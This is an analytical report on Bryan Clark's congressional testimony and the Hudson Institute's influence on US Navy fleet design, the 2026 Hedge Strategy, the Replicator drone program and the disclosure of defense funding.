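# Bryan Clark's Testimony to Congress and the Hudson Institute's Influence on US Defense Policy

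## Who Bryan Clark is, and how a think tank's advice can reach defense law

Bryan Clark is an American defense analyst and retired Navy submariner. He directs the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Since 2015 he has testified to Congress on undersea warfare, fleet design, electronic warfare, drones and how the Pentagon buys weapons. Some defense laws and Pentagon programs now look much like what he recommended. Whether this is because of him is harder to say, and depends partly on where he has worked, who funds his employer and what Congress does with testimony after a hearing.

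Clark served on submarines as an enlisted sailor and later as an officer, according to his official Hudson Institute biography, *Bryan Clark*. He worked on the Navy's headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, staying on after he retired from the service in 2008. There he led studies and took part in two of the Pentagon's periodic strategy reviews. He then became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, and led the development of Navy strategy. From 2013 to 2019 he was at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, where he ran studies for several Pentagon offices, including its research agency DARPA. Clark had therefore worked in or for the Pentagon for years before he joined Hudson, and he and officials could exchange ideas outside congressional hearings.

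Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist from the RAND Corporation, founded Hudson as a Cold War research institute in 1961 in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. Its first major research contract came from the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense. The institute moved to Indianapolis in 1984, after Kahn's death, and to Washington in 2004. Many reporters and scholars call it neoconservative, as have some of its own officers, while others call it conservative. It has close ties to Republican administrations. Vice President Mike Pence chose Hudson for a major speech on China in 2018, and former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo joined in 2021. Hudson had 87 employees in 2023. In 2025 it took in $67 million and spent $24.5 million.

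### From the witness table to the statute

A committee's chair, working through staff, normally chooses the witnesses, and the minority party usually gets to pick someone too. An invitation is therefore a sign that someone on the committee already wanted that witness's view on the record.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) require witnesses to submit a written statement at least 48 hours in advance and limit their spoken remarks to a brief summary. Each member then has five minutes for questions and answers. Because speaking time is short, the detail goes in the written statement. In the printed record of Clark's 2023 appearance, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), his opening remarks take up about two pages and his prepared material about twenty. Two members are enough for a quorum to take testimony, and members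 can also send written questions afterwards.

Congressional testimony is not binding. The House and Senate armed services committees write policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes programs each year. Each committee drafts its own bill, then debates, amends and votes on it in a session called a markup. Each chamber passes a version, negotiators agree on a single text, and both chambers vote again before the bill goes to the president. A think tank's idea can enter at any of these stages, through a staff draft or a legislator's amendment, and the public record seldom shows who suggested it.

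The idea's effect then depends on where Congress puts it. A provision in the NDAA itself has the force of law. The fiscal 2026 act, for example, directed the Pentagon to set up a working group on the capacity of the American small-drone industry, according to a speaker at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Committees also publish a report alongside each bill, in which they can tell the Pentagon to brief them or study a question. This report language is not law, but officials usually comply because the same committee will write next year's bill. Funding comes from a separate appropriations law, which other committees draft, so an idea can be written into the NDAA and still go unfunded.

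### What Clark has told Congress

Clark's early testimony dealt mostly with the Navy. In *Undersea Warfare Game Changers*, he warned a House subcommittee that rivals were getting better at finding American submarines, and urged the Navy to build a "family" of undersea systems around its crewed boats. In *The Future of Warfare*, he told senators that the Pentagon should field new technology quickly instead of planning weapons that would arrive in 10 to 15 years. In *Options and Considerations for Achieving a 355-ship Navy* (2017), he addressed the size of the fleet. His subjects broadened after he moved to Hudson.

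| Date | Hearing | Clark's employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | House Armed Services seapower subcommittee, on undersea warfare | CSBA |
| 2015 | Senate Armed Services, on the future of warfare | CSBA |
| March 2017 | Fleet design | CSBA |
| July 25, 2017 | Senate Armed Services seapower subcommittee, on a 355-ship Navy | CSBA |
| June 2020 | House Armed Services, on Navy force structure | Hudson |
| March 19, 2021 | House Armed Services cyber and technology subcommittee, on the electromagnetic spectrum | Hudson |
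| October 19, 2023 | House Armed Services cyber and technology subcommittee, on the Replicator drone program | Hudson |
| July 24, 2024 | House Oversight national security subcommittee, on wasteful Pentagon spending | Hudson |
| May 21, 2025 | Senate Armed Services subcommittee, on Navy uncrewed systems (postponed) | Hudson |

The hearing in the last row, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on Navy unmanned systems* (2025), did not take place on its scheduled date. Its listing names Clark and a retired rear admiral as witnesses, and the committee still listed it as postponed in mid-2026. In April 2026, the committee held a hearing on a closely related subject, *To receive testimony on maritime unmanned surface vessels* (2026), with serving officials as witnesses and without Clark.

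The idea behind much of Clark's later advice is clearest in his testimony at the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2021). He and his Hudson colleagues Dan Patt and Timothy Walton call it decision-centric warfare, which means winning by confusing an enemy and slowing its decisions instead of destroying its forces one by one. A commander who can combine ships, drones, sensors and jammers in many ways can keep changing plans, and the enemy has to prepare for all of them.

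In *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies*, Clark (2021) extended the idea from fighting to buying equipment. He objected to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the Pentagon then used to approve requirements for new weapons. Under JCIDS, he argued, planners assumed a future scenario, guessed how the enemy and America's allies would behave in it, worked out what US forces would need, and wrote requirements for what they lacked. The guesses depended on one another, so a few wrong ones could leave the military with the wrong equipment and no money to change it. Clark wanted planners to value adaptability above predicted performance against a particular threat, and to put off committing to a single solution as long as possible.

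Clark's main historical evidence was the Second World War, in which Britain and the United States updated their radars, jammers and navigation aids faster than the Axis did. This is suggestive, but the Allies had other advantages. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another witness at the 2023 hearing, pointed out that Allied factories at their peak produced more than three and a half times as many tanks and airplanes as the Axis. The Allied victory could therefore also be evidence that numbers decide wars. Clark did allow that adaptability is not enough by itself. A powerful search radar, for example, reveals its position whenever it transmits, however good its software is.

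Three years later Clark brought a version of this argument to the House Oversight Committee, whose job is to look for waste and mismanagement. He blamed the Pentagon's buying process for three well-known disappointments:

- The F-35 fighter was a decade late and about $200 billion over its original cost estimate. Its requirements called for technology that did not exist when the program began, and production started before the design was finished.
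- The Navy bought 35 Littoral Combat Ships, small warships that were supposed to swap equipment for different missions. It fielded only one of the planned mission packages, for clearing mines, and that took two decades. It was also retiring about a third of the ships early, which Clark counted as more than $6 billion largely wasted.
- The Army spent over $2 billion on a new scout helicopter, then canceled it on the belated realization that drones and satellites could do the scouting and that crewed helicopters would not survive it.

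Clark argued that program managers can really adjust only the schedule, although acquisition officials often say they balance cost, schedule and performance, which they call the "Iron Triangle." The requirements process fixes performance and the budget fixes cost, so when the technology isn't ready, the manager delays. Contractors charge overhead for every extra day, so the total cost rises anyway.

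He proposed a different triangle, in which managers would balance how well a system addresses a near-term military problem, how many copies the Pentagon can afford to field, and, more unusually, how troops intend to use it. If a drone falls short, its program office could work with operators on new tactics or pair it with another system, instead of spending five more years on a better drone. He exempted crewed ships and some aircraft, which last for decades and still need long-range planning.

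Clark's diagnosis of the old triangle is persuasive, but his proposed solution has less support because he drew his evidence from a few notorious failures and did not compare them with programs that went through the same process and succeeded. The witnesses also disagreed about the source of the problem. In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Wasteful Spending and Inefficiencies* (2024), Moshe Schwartz of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, puts more weight on excessive rules and a workforce held accountable for compliance instead of results.

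Clark also has contact with lawmakers and their staff outside hearings. Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the 2021 spectrum hearing, was on the program with Clark less than two months later for the Hudson Institute's online event *The US Military and Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority* (2021). The Hudson Institute also planned, and then postponed, a panel that Clark was to moderate, with speakers including the policy and budget director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and a House Appropriations aide. People in those jobs help write the bills, so a conversation with one of them could matter more than five minutes of testimony, and it would leave almost no record.

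### Who pays, and what witnesses must disclose

Hudson takes money from individuals, foundations, governments and companies, including some that make weapons. House rules require outside witnesses to report federal contracts and foreign government money from the previous 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing. The armed services committee also asks about payments from any organization with a material interest in the subject.

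On the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses* (2021), Clark reported a Pentagon contract for work on "Electromagnetic Warfare Strategy," worth $27,461 in 2020 and $85,278 in 2021. He also reported general support for Hudson from Lockheed Martin ($60,000 in 2018, $85,000 in 2019 and $75,000 in 2020) and $55,480 from BAE Systems in 2021 for his own center. These are small sums for Hudson; Lockheed's 2019 payment was about 0.15 percent of the institute's revenue that year. BAE gave less than Lockheed, but its money is more directly related to Clark's testimony, since BAE makes electronic warfare equipment and Clark was advising Congress on electronic warfare.

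In 2021 The Intercept reported, based on tax filings, that Hudson had received about $2.24 million from American defense contractors since 2019, roughly ten times the company payments on Clark's form for 2019 to 2021. The two figures measure different things, because the form covers only funders with a stake in one hearing's subject, as judged by the witness. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy, a think tank critical of Pentagon spending, told The Intercept that Hudson had a conflict of interest when it argued for bigger defense budgets while taking money from the Pentagon and its contractors, and that it should disclose this.

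Hudson's most damaging episode came earlier and did not involve Clark. The New York Times reported in 2016 that Huntington Ingalls, which builds the Navy's aircraft carriers, had helped pay for a Hudson analysis favoring more carriers, and that the House Armed Services Committee received the analysis with no mention of the company's funding. Hudson admitted the omission and called it a "mistake." The American Prospect later found that Hudson had received more than $100,000 from Taiwan's representative office in 2018, and that its researchers had not mentioned the money in articles urging closer ties with Taiwan.

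Clark's own record on disclosure is better than that. For the 2023 Replicator hearing he listed money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, and Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* said this should be "the gold standard of transparency in Washington." The praise carries some weight because the magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which generally opposes the military buildup that Hudson favors. The article did criticize the disclosure system, because many House witnesses avoid disclosing their employers' funding by saying they are testifying in a personal capacity, and the Senate asks for no disclosure at all. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), also found that the House rule misses some foreign conflicts of interest.

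None of this proves that a donor changed Clark's testimony. He told the Oversight Committee that the F-35, Lockheed's biggest program, should be the exception in future buying, and Lockheed is unlikely to want to pay for that advice. But several of his recommendations would mean more orders for firms that make drones and electronic warfare gear, and some of Hudson's donors are in those businesses.

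### How to tell influence from coincidence

The best evidence that advice shaped a policy is a statement, by an official or in an official document, that the idea came from Hudson's work. Even such a statement calls for some caution, since officials can be generous to people they like, or may cite a study to support a decision they had already made.

Work that the government commissioned comes next. A contract proves that an office wanted the analysis, and the office presumably received it, which is more than can be shown for most think tank reports. But a contract doesn't prove that anyone acted on the result. In 1968, for example, Congress's auditors looked at Hudson's civil defense contracts and concluded that one study had added "nothing to the state of the art."

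Resemblance, where a policy matches the advice but no document connects the two, is the weakest evidence of influence and by far the easiest to find. Sometimes the dates alone rule out the advice as the policy's source. Clark testified about a 355-ship Navy on July 25, 2017, and the NDAA for the following year made 355 ships national policy. But a week before he testified, Everett Pyatt, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, had noted in *Acquiring the Future Navy* (2017) that both armed services committees' drafts already backed that number. Ideas can also pass from the Pentagon to Clark. In 2021 he praised the Pentagon's new spectrum strategy for its stress on adaptability, so a later program that stressed adaptability might owe more to that strategy than to him.

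Even when the dates fit, several people have usually given the same advice. All three witnesses at the 2023 Replicator hearing, from three different think tanks, saw merit in fielding large numbers of cheap drones, and the Pentagon had announced the program before they testified. If a dozen people urge the same step and the government takes it, the match is equally good evidence of influence for each of them, and the government might have done the same without any one of them. A match is stronger evidence when the advice was unusual, such as a particular number of ships or a mechanism nobody else was proposing, and when it came before officials had begun moving that way themselves.

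## The Navy's fleet: the 2020 proposal and the 2026 Hedge Strategy

Clark's fleet designs first came before Congress through the fiscal 2016 NDAA, which ordered three independent studies of what the Navy should look like in 2030. CSBA, where Clark then worked, wrote one of them. In *Statement Before the House Armed Services Committee on Future Fleet Architecture Studies*, Clark (2017) urged members to rethink the fleet while every major type of ship was in transition. But in *Future Fleet Architecture Studies*, the Navy's witness, Rear Admiral Jesse Wilson (2017), told them that the chief of naval operations had not endorsed any of the three studies.

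### The fleet Clark proposed

Clark, by then at Hudson, testified again before the House seapower subcommittee on June 4, 2020. The Navy had just under 300 ships and an official goal of 355. In his prepared statement, *Future Force Structure Requirements for the United States Navy*, Clark argued that the Navy's plans still relied on ships that were too few and too large.

Clark argues that China, Russia and Iran can cover the waters near their own coasts with sensors and missiles. If the American fleet consists mainly of a few big ships, the enemy knows what to look for, and one large salvo could do enormous damage. In a smaller crisis, commanders have to choose between sending a heavily defended force that looks provocative and sending something too weak to be safe. At the hearing, he cited a recent standoff between China and Malaysia, to which the Navy had sent a Littoral Combat Ship. He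 thought this response was the right size, but that the Navy had too few ships suited to it. More and smaller ships would also serve his larger aim of decision-centric warfare.

He wanted other surface ships to take over many of the strike missions flown from aircraft carriers. With long-range missiles, a carrier's jets can hit targets 1,000 nautical miles away without refueling. But each missile costs the same as one fired from a ship, and the Navy must also pay for the air wing and the carrier's escorts.

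Clark proposed a 2045 fleet with 10 carriers, 77 cruisers and destroyers, 52 frigates and Littoral Combat Ships, and 91 corvettes, which are warships smaller than frigates. It would also have 112 medium uncrewed surface vessels and 40 extra-large uncrewed submarines. Crewed submarines, amphibious ships and about 110 supply, command and support ships would bring the total to 625 vessels, 473 of them crewed. The design includes many support ships because a scattered fleet is harder to refuel and rearm.

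Clark said the Navy could build this fleet within its 2021 shipbuilding budget, adjusted for inflation, and run it for 3 to 10 percent more than it was then spending, even though the fleet would have twice as many vessels. His statement supports this claim with two charts but omits the details of the shipbuilding plan as beyond its scope. It does show that spreading weapons across smaller ships can cost more. A frigate carries a third of a destroyer's weapons at about two-thirds of the price, so the Navy pays twice as much for each missile the ship can carry. Clark therefore did not replace destroyers with frigates, and looked to the corvettes for extra firepower.

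The corvettes were the most unusual part of the plan because they would replace a ship the Navy already wanted, the large uncrewed surface vessel. This vessel would be 200 to 300 feet long and carry anti-ship and land-attack missiles with few or no people aboard. Clark objected that nobody would be there to fix it when it broke down at sea. It might also be unable to protect itself, so a rival such as China could herd it away and board it. To prevent that, the Navy would have to keep it close to a destroyer or cruiser, where it would do little more than carry extra missiles.

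A crewed corvette of similar size could carry the same kind of missiles and also patrol, train with allies, go where larger warships can't, and give junior officers a command. Clark told members that the difference in cost was "not that significant," but he gave no figures. Ninety-one corvettes would need crews for decades, and Clark had himself criticized the existing fleet for the cost of running crewed ships.

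### Did the 2020 testimony change the law?

At first sight, Congress followed Clark's advice. He told the subcommittee not to rush uncrewed ships into production, and seven months later the fiscal 2021 NDAA slowed that move.

At the hearing, Representative Rob Wittman, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the Navy was ready for serial production of uncrewed surface vessels (printed record: House Armed Services Committee, *Future Force Structure Requirements for the United States Navy*, 2022). Gary Roughead, a retired admiral and former chief of naval operations, said it was not, though he wanted the Navy to push prototypes much harder. Clark agreed and said the Navy should wait several years between fielding a prototype and starting serial production. He then made his case for the corvette.

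Ronald O'Rourke's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021), a report for Congress's research service, reproduces two relevant sections of the law. Section 122 bars the Navy from awarding a construction contract for a medium or large uncrewed surface vessel until it has run the propulsion and electrical systems on land for 720 hours (30 days) without any maintenance or repair. Section 227 covers earlier contracts and weapons. The text, in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), bars the Navy from arming these vessels until the secretary of defense certifies that they will comply with the law of armed conflict and are the "most appropriate surface vessel" for the job. The Navy must first compare them with alternatives, including modified amphibious ships, converted container ships and new warship designs.

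The law doesn't mention corvettes, and its closest link to Clark's advice is that his corvette would count as a new warship design. The House committee's preferred alternative was to convert two existing fast transport ships for the Navy to experiment with, and it recommended $45 million for this.

There are also good reasons to think Congress would have acted without him. Wittman had said in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, that he did not believe uncrewed vessels were ready to enter the fleet. The subcommittee's chairman, Joe Courtney, told the same hearing that staff had been working since March and that many of the drafts for that year's bill were "pretty much on the runway." O'Rourke records that some of the defense committees had raised similar worries about the previous year's budget.

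The Senate made the strictest demand, for the 30-day test, while Clark was testifying to the House. Senators wanted the test because the Navy expected these vessels to run for 30 days without maintenance, and its prototypes had run for only two or three. The prototypes also had about a quarter of the planned ship's tonnage. In the explanations O'Rourke quotes, the committees cite problems like these and earlier shipbuilding failures, and don't mention Clark or Hudson.

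This is only a loose resemblance. O'Rourke, the third witness at the hearing, told members he had seen little analysis showing that the Navy's plan for uncrewed ships was the best way to spread out the fleet. The comparison of alternatives that the law requires addresses his complaint at least as well as it addresses Clark's.

The White House budget office "strongly" objected to the Senate's version of the limits, which withheld money for more prototypes. Congress provided $238.9 million of the $579.9 million the Navy had requested for large uncrewed vessels of all kinds. In the October 2021 update of his report, O'Rourke wrote that the Navy had restructured the large surface vessel program to comply with the limits, leaving more time before serial production.

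### Battle Force 2045

Clark could influence fleet planning more directly through the Pentagon. He told the June hearing that Hudson had been working on the math for its proposed fleet with both the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had rejected the Navy's latest plan and put his deputy, David Norquist, in charge of a new one, the Future Naval Force Study.

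The Pentagon had Hudson's work before Clark testified. According to The War Zone's *The Pentagon's Highly Questionable Proposals For A Navy With Over 500 Ships*, Defense News obtained two draft fleet designs from April 2020, one that Hudson produced for Defense Secretary Esper's office and one that the Pentagon's cost assessment office produced for it. Each cut the number of large carriers to nine and added dozens of uncrewed vessels, for a fleet of up to 534 vessels.

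That fall Hudson published its own version, *American Sea Power at a Crossroads*, with 581 vessels, up from no more than 534 in April but down from 625 in June. Some of this variation may come from what each version counted as a ship, but it also suggests that the exact number was not the important part. On October 6 Esper announced "Battle Force 2045" at CSBA, Clark's former employer. Burgess (2020) reported in Seapower magazine that Esper called for more than 500 crewed and uncrewed ships.

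Hudson and the Pentagon seem to disagree about who designed the fleets behind the new plan. In *Battle Force 2045 Could Work*, Clark and Walton wrote that Hudson had contributed "one of three fleet designs." USNI News' *Hudson Recommends 581 Ships, New Class of Corvette* likewise described Hudson's report as the first of three inputs to the Pentagon study. But Inside Defense added a clarification to its own story, saying that the three alternative fleets came from the Navy, the Joint Staff and the cost assessment office, while Hudson gave feedback and its report was a separate document.

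The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. Hudson could have drawn up a full design in the spring that officials used for comparison but did not include among the three they formally tested. The leaked drafts strongly suggest that Hudson did more than comment on other people's work. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's summary of his remarks, Esper lists the participants as the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Joint Staff, his own office and "outside advisors." *Secretary Esper Previews the Future Navy*, from the rival think tank CSIS, credits Hudson by name, along with the Navy and Esper's staff, for the analysis behind the plan.

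Esper's plan and Hudson's both had more small ships, more supply ships, many more uncrewed vessels and probably fewer big carriers, but Esper may not have taken these ideas from Hudson. CSIS points out that strategists had long discussed such changes, and the Navy's 2019 planning was already heading the same way. Esper
 departed from some of Hudson's more distinctive advice. He wanted to build three attack submarines a year as soon as possible, while Clark and Walton named a third submarine as the kind of expense that could make the plan fail. CSIS describes the small warships in Esper's fleet as Littoral Combat Ships and frigates, and does not mention Clark's corvettes.

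Critics objected to the cost of Esper's fleet, which Mark Cancian and Adam Saxton of CSIS estimated at about $30.6 billion a year for shipbuilding. The Navy had received $24 billion in fiscal 2020 and requested only $19.9 billion for 2021. The War Zone doubted that the Navy could find the crews or that its shipyards could cope. The shipyards already had such a backlog that one attack submarine, the Boise, was on course to sit idle for about eight years awaiting routine repairs.

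In December 2020, after President Trump had fired Esper and lost the election, his administration sent Congress a shipbuilding plan based on the study. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Navy's total annual budget would have to grow from about $200 billion to $279 billion by 2051. Shipbuilding alone would cost more than $1 trillion over 30 years, a yearly rate "unprecedented since World War II," according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Confronts $1 Trillion Cost for Trump's 500-Ship Navy Plan*.

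These are estimates for the Pentagon's fleet, and Clark could fairly reply that Hudson's was designed to be cheaper. Attack submarines cost about $4 billion each, so buying fewer of them would explain some of the difference. Still, Hudson claimed that it could build 581 vessels for roughly two-thirds of what CSIS thought a fleet of more than 500 would cost, and it is doubtful that using smaller ships would save that much.

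The Biden administration dropped the plan as a goal. Its first long-range plan, described in the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the Navy's Fiscal Year 2022 Shipbuilding Plan* (2021), set a lower target for crewed ships. A Navy assessment in 2023 raised that target to 381, just below the bottom of the 2020 study's range. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the budget office expected the resulting plan to cost 46 percent more than Congress had historically provided.

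| Date | Plan | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Clark's testimony | 473 crewed, 152 uncrewed |
| Fall 2020 | Hudson's published report | 581, of which more than 200 uncrewed or with small crews |
| October 2020 | Esper's Battle Force 2045 | More than 500 |
| 2020 | Future Naval Force Study | 382 to 446 crewed, 143 to 242 uncrewed |
| December 2020 | Trump administration's shipbuilding plan | 403 crewed, 143 uncrewed |
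| 2021 | Biden administration's first plan | 321 to 372 crewed |
| 2023 | Navy assessment | 381 crewed |

### From one fleet to a hedge

Clark's 2020 fleet was a single design for everything from patrols to a war over Taiwan. In *Hedging Bets*, a 2024 Hudson report, he and Dan Patt proposed building a separate, largely uncrewed "hedge force" solely for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and designing the main force for everything else. Designing the whole force around an invasion would leave the Pentagon with expensive equipment poorly suited to the crises it meets in most years, but ignoring the possibility would risk a catastrophic defeat. Like insurance, a hedge force makes sense only if it costs little compared with the alternative, which here is redesigning the main force.

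In late January 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, announced a "Hedge Strategy" for the Navy, which he had previewed earlier that month. According to DefenseScoop's *CNO outlines vision for unmanned systems in Navy's new 'hedge strategy'*, he said it was for situations "too consequential to ignore but too unlikely to drive our overall fleet design," which is the same argument Clark and Patt make.

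The U.S. Navy's two-page summary of the strategy explicitly credits Clark and Patt, with the line "Derived from Clark and Patt." The line apparently belongs to a chart that sets the main fleet and the specialized forces against the range of possible conflicts, so it may cover only the central idea and not the whole strategy. Caudle also said that Clark had "strongly influenced" the strategy, but he said this on a panel that Clark was moderating, where compliments are easy to give. The printed line is better evidence because the Navy had no need to be polite in a summary sheet.

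Clark and Patt get credit more for the argument than for the word "hedge," which people in the Pentagon and Congress were already using. In 2023, House appropriators proposed funding a "hedge portfolio" of cheap, numerous systems at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Clark talked about hedging at the Replicator hearing that October. By 2024, the idea of using cheap drones as insurance was widely shared. The Navy seems to have taken its rule for dividing work between the main fleet and the specialized force from Clark and Patt.

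The Navy also changed the idea a good deal. Its summary defines these terms, among others:

- The main battle force is the conventional fleet, built to fight any adversary.
- "Tailored offsets" are specialized tools for a particular threat or place. Caudle's examples included expendable uncrewed boats, uncrewed submarines that deny an enemy the use of an area, and cheap drone interceptors.
- "Tailored forces" are units put together for a specific problem, from these tools, from ordinary warships, or from both.

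Clark and Patt's hedge force would be separate from the main force and prepare for one scenario. The Navy's version can include the main force and, according to the summary, is "not a point solution to a specific crisis." The strategy has five components, including plans to send out ships that are between deployments, work with allies and give local commanders more freedom. Some of this is sensible, but covering so much makes the strategy less useful for deciding what to buy.

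One argument, that the Navy relies too heavily on carrier groups, predates *Hedging Bets*. In *A Guide to the Fleet the United States Needs*, a preview of the CSBA study that Congress had ordered, Clark and McGrath criticized the Navy for answering every crisis with a "one size fits all" carrier group. Nine years later, Caudle complained that the habit of relying on carrier groups had held back tailored forces.

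The strategy's obvious weakness is that outsiders can't tell how much it will change. The summary gives no vessel numbers, budget or dates, and the Navy says it will carry out the strategy through a classified campaign plan. Caudle said the strategy was meant to establish how much of each kind of force is enough, but the public version doesn't include those amounts.

The logic also depends on an invasion of Taiwan being unlikely. At the 2020 hearing, Roughead predicted that Taiwan would become a more probable flashpoint. If he was right, planning for an invasion as an exception is harder to justify, and a hedge force that was meant to be small would have to grow.

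The Hedge Strategy also competes for money with President Trump's "Golden Fleet," which Caudle was backing when he presented the strategy. The Golden Fleet includes a new class of battleships that, DefenseScoop noted, experts think may never sail because of the cost and time needed to build them. A hedge is supposed to spare the Navy from buying a more elaborate main fleet. If the Navy buys the battleships as well, it will pay for the hedge but save little, and it will move away from the smaller ships that Clark has recommended since 2020.

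The Modular Attack Surface Craft, a program for uncrewed vessels in three sizes, is the closest thing to a hedge force in the Navy's shipbuilding. The Navy asked companies for designs in 2025, after *Hedging Bets* but before the Hedge Strategy, so the strategy can't have started the program. According to an article republished by the Alaska Veterans Museum, swarms of drones in the Taiwan Strait could slow a Chinese invasion fleet but not stop it, and crewed surface ships would struggle to get close enough to fire and survive. Submarines and the uncrewed craft would therefore do much of the early shooting. The article cites Hudson wargames and modeling in favor of uncrewed launchers with 16 to 32 missiles each. The largest of the Navy's three designs would carry 16.

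This is in tension with Clark's advice in 2020, when he wanted crewed corvettes because an uncrewed missile ship could break down or be boarded. Boarding matters less once a war has begun, and a vessel built for one battle doesn't need to patrol or train with allies, but breakdowns matter just as much as they did then.

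## The Replicator drone program: Clark's 2023 testimony and what followed

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in late August 2023. Within 18 to 24 months, the Pentagon would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The drones were supposed to offset China's larger numbers and its shorter distance to a likely war zone in the western Pacific.

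On October 19, Mike Gallagher, chair of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and innovation, asked three outside experts what Replicator was and whether it could work. Almost two months into the program's schedule, Congress still had few details. According to the committee's printed record, Clark congratulated members on getting the Pentagon to talk about the program at all. He said the hearing had already led to a series of conversations between the witnesses and defense officials.

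### Why Clark thought numbers would not be enough

In his written statement, Clark (2023) saw little evidence that industry could deliver thousands of useful drones in two years, because the military had bought too few to give manufacturers a reason to expand. But he thought Replicator would disappoint even if the drones arrived on time. A war over Taiwan would be fought near China, whose military has no worldwide commitments to distract it. China can field targets more cheaply than the United States can hit them, so the Pentagon will always be catching up if it competes on numbers alone.

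Clark gave no prices for this comparison, and the answer surely depends on the target. Ships that can carry an invasion force cost much more than decoys, and China probably couldn't replace the ships quickly during a war.

His other objection was that a bigger force can still be predictable. Chinese planners study which combinations of ships, aircraft and networks the Americans are likely to use, then build weapons to attack the weak links, an approach known as system destruction warfare. If each drone only follows a crewed ship or jet and extends its reach, that approach still works. Clark wanted drones to be separate units that commanders could combine with crewed ones in many different ways, an application of decision-centric warfare.

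This affected which drones Clark thought the Pentagon should buy. A machine can run by itself for a long time if its job is simple, or do something complicated for a short time, but building one that can do complicated work for a long time takes years of research. A land mine can last about 50 years because it only has to react to contact. The Navy's planned uncrewed missile ship would have to run its own complicated systems for long periods, so Clark suggested making it "optionally uncrewed," running itself only for short stretches. The Air Force could likewise use its new drones to jam enemy radars instead of having them dodge defenses and drop bombs.

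Clark compared the choice to automating a parcel warehouse. A company can spend years trying to build a robot that walks to a shelf, recognizes an item and picks it up, or it can buy simple carts that bring the shelves to a person to pick from. Clark thought the Pentagon was too often trying to build the first kind of robot when it should have been reorganizing its operations around simpler machines.

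### How he wanted the Pentagon to choose and connect drones

Clark told the subcommittee that Replicator lacked a sound method for choosing its drones. Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the region, would name a problem and senior officials would rank it. Clark called the next step "vague." The Defense Innovation Unit would buy drones and hand them to the Army, Navy and other services, which would have to make them work together. The services have a poor record of connecting their equipment to one another's.

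His alternative had six steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. A regional commander describes a problem that the forces there face now.
2. Analysts use simulations to find combinations of crewed and uncrewed systems that might solve it.
3. An office with its own money picks the promising ones and pays for the work of putting them together.
4. Troops and engineers try out prototypes, with stand-ins such as civilian ships where necessary.
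5. Programmers connect the software of the combinations that work.
6. The commander tests the result in the field, and the Pentagon either buys it in useful numbers or changes it.

One of Clark's diagrams applies this to an enemy submarine crossing an area the Navy wants to close, with the work split among several machines. Sensors on the seabed detect the submarine, an aerial drone drops listening buoys to track it, and uncrewed boats towing sonar follow it. The crew of a patrol plane directs the operation.

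He considered the third step largely missing from the Pentagon's work on drones and thought the fourth happened too seldom. He told members that two or three prototyping events a year were not enough because tactics had to keep changing along with the equipment. He said Australia had a better way of analyzing its options. Hudson was working with Australia's defense department on drones at the time, so Clark knew the example well but was also praising a Hudson partner.

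Software was a larger problem because the American military has tens of thousands of existing vehicles and systems that might have to exchange data with hundreds of new drone types. Clark argued that an earlier Pentagon networking strategy had wrongly assumed that every system would eventually connect to every other. He proposed connecting only the combinations that had proved useful. The government would own the interfaces between programs, much as Apple controls how outside apps connect to the iPhone, and companies would compete to write the rest of the software.

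Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons made this even harder. Clark said commanders and operators must have a chance to decide whether a drone uses lethal force, and the command software has to allow this while following the rules of engagement. He called this "not trivial," and it would require work on the software long after the drones had reached the troops.

Clark's four formal recommendations were mostly about who should run Replicator. He wanted the Pentagon to make it a permanent process, fund the offices in charge, give two of them program managers, and hire more software managers for the Pentagon's chief data and AI office. Clark said openly that the arrangement came from Section 904 of the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, which assigned a similar job to three existing Pentagon officials. Senators had written the section before he testified, so he could at most have helped it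 advance.

### Where the other witnesses disagreed

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought the military needed large numbers of cheap weapons. In his written statement, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), he called Replicator necessary to reverse a "decades-long death spiral" in which weapons cost more and the military buys fewer of them. He told members that Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial models. Replicator would not match that rate even if it met every goal.

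Clark drew a different lesson from the same war. He thought the Ukrainians succeeded against the Russians because of how they organized their drones and adjusted their tactics in the field, not because they used large numbers of drones.

The war in Ukraine can't settle this, because Ukraine had large numbers of drones and adapted quickly at the same time. Losing thousands of drones a month may have helped its troops learn so fast. Scharre and Clark also agreed more than it seemed. Scharre wanted troops and developers to experiment together, and Clark later wrote that the Pentagon should use existing systems to reach the scale Replicator needed. They mainly disagreed about whether a large stock of cheap drones is worth having before the military has worked out the tactics and software to go with it. Scharre seems to have thought it is, while Clark thought China would just face a bigger version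 of a force it already knew how to fight.

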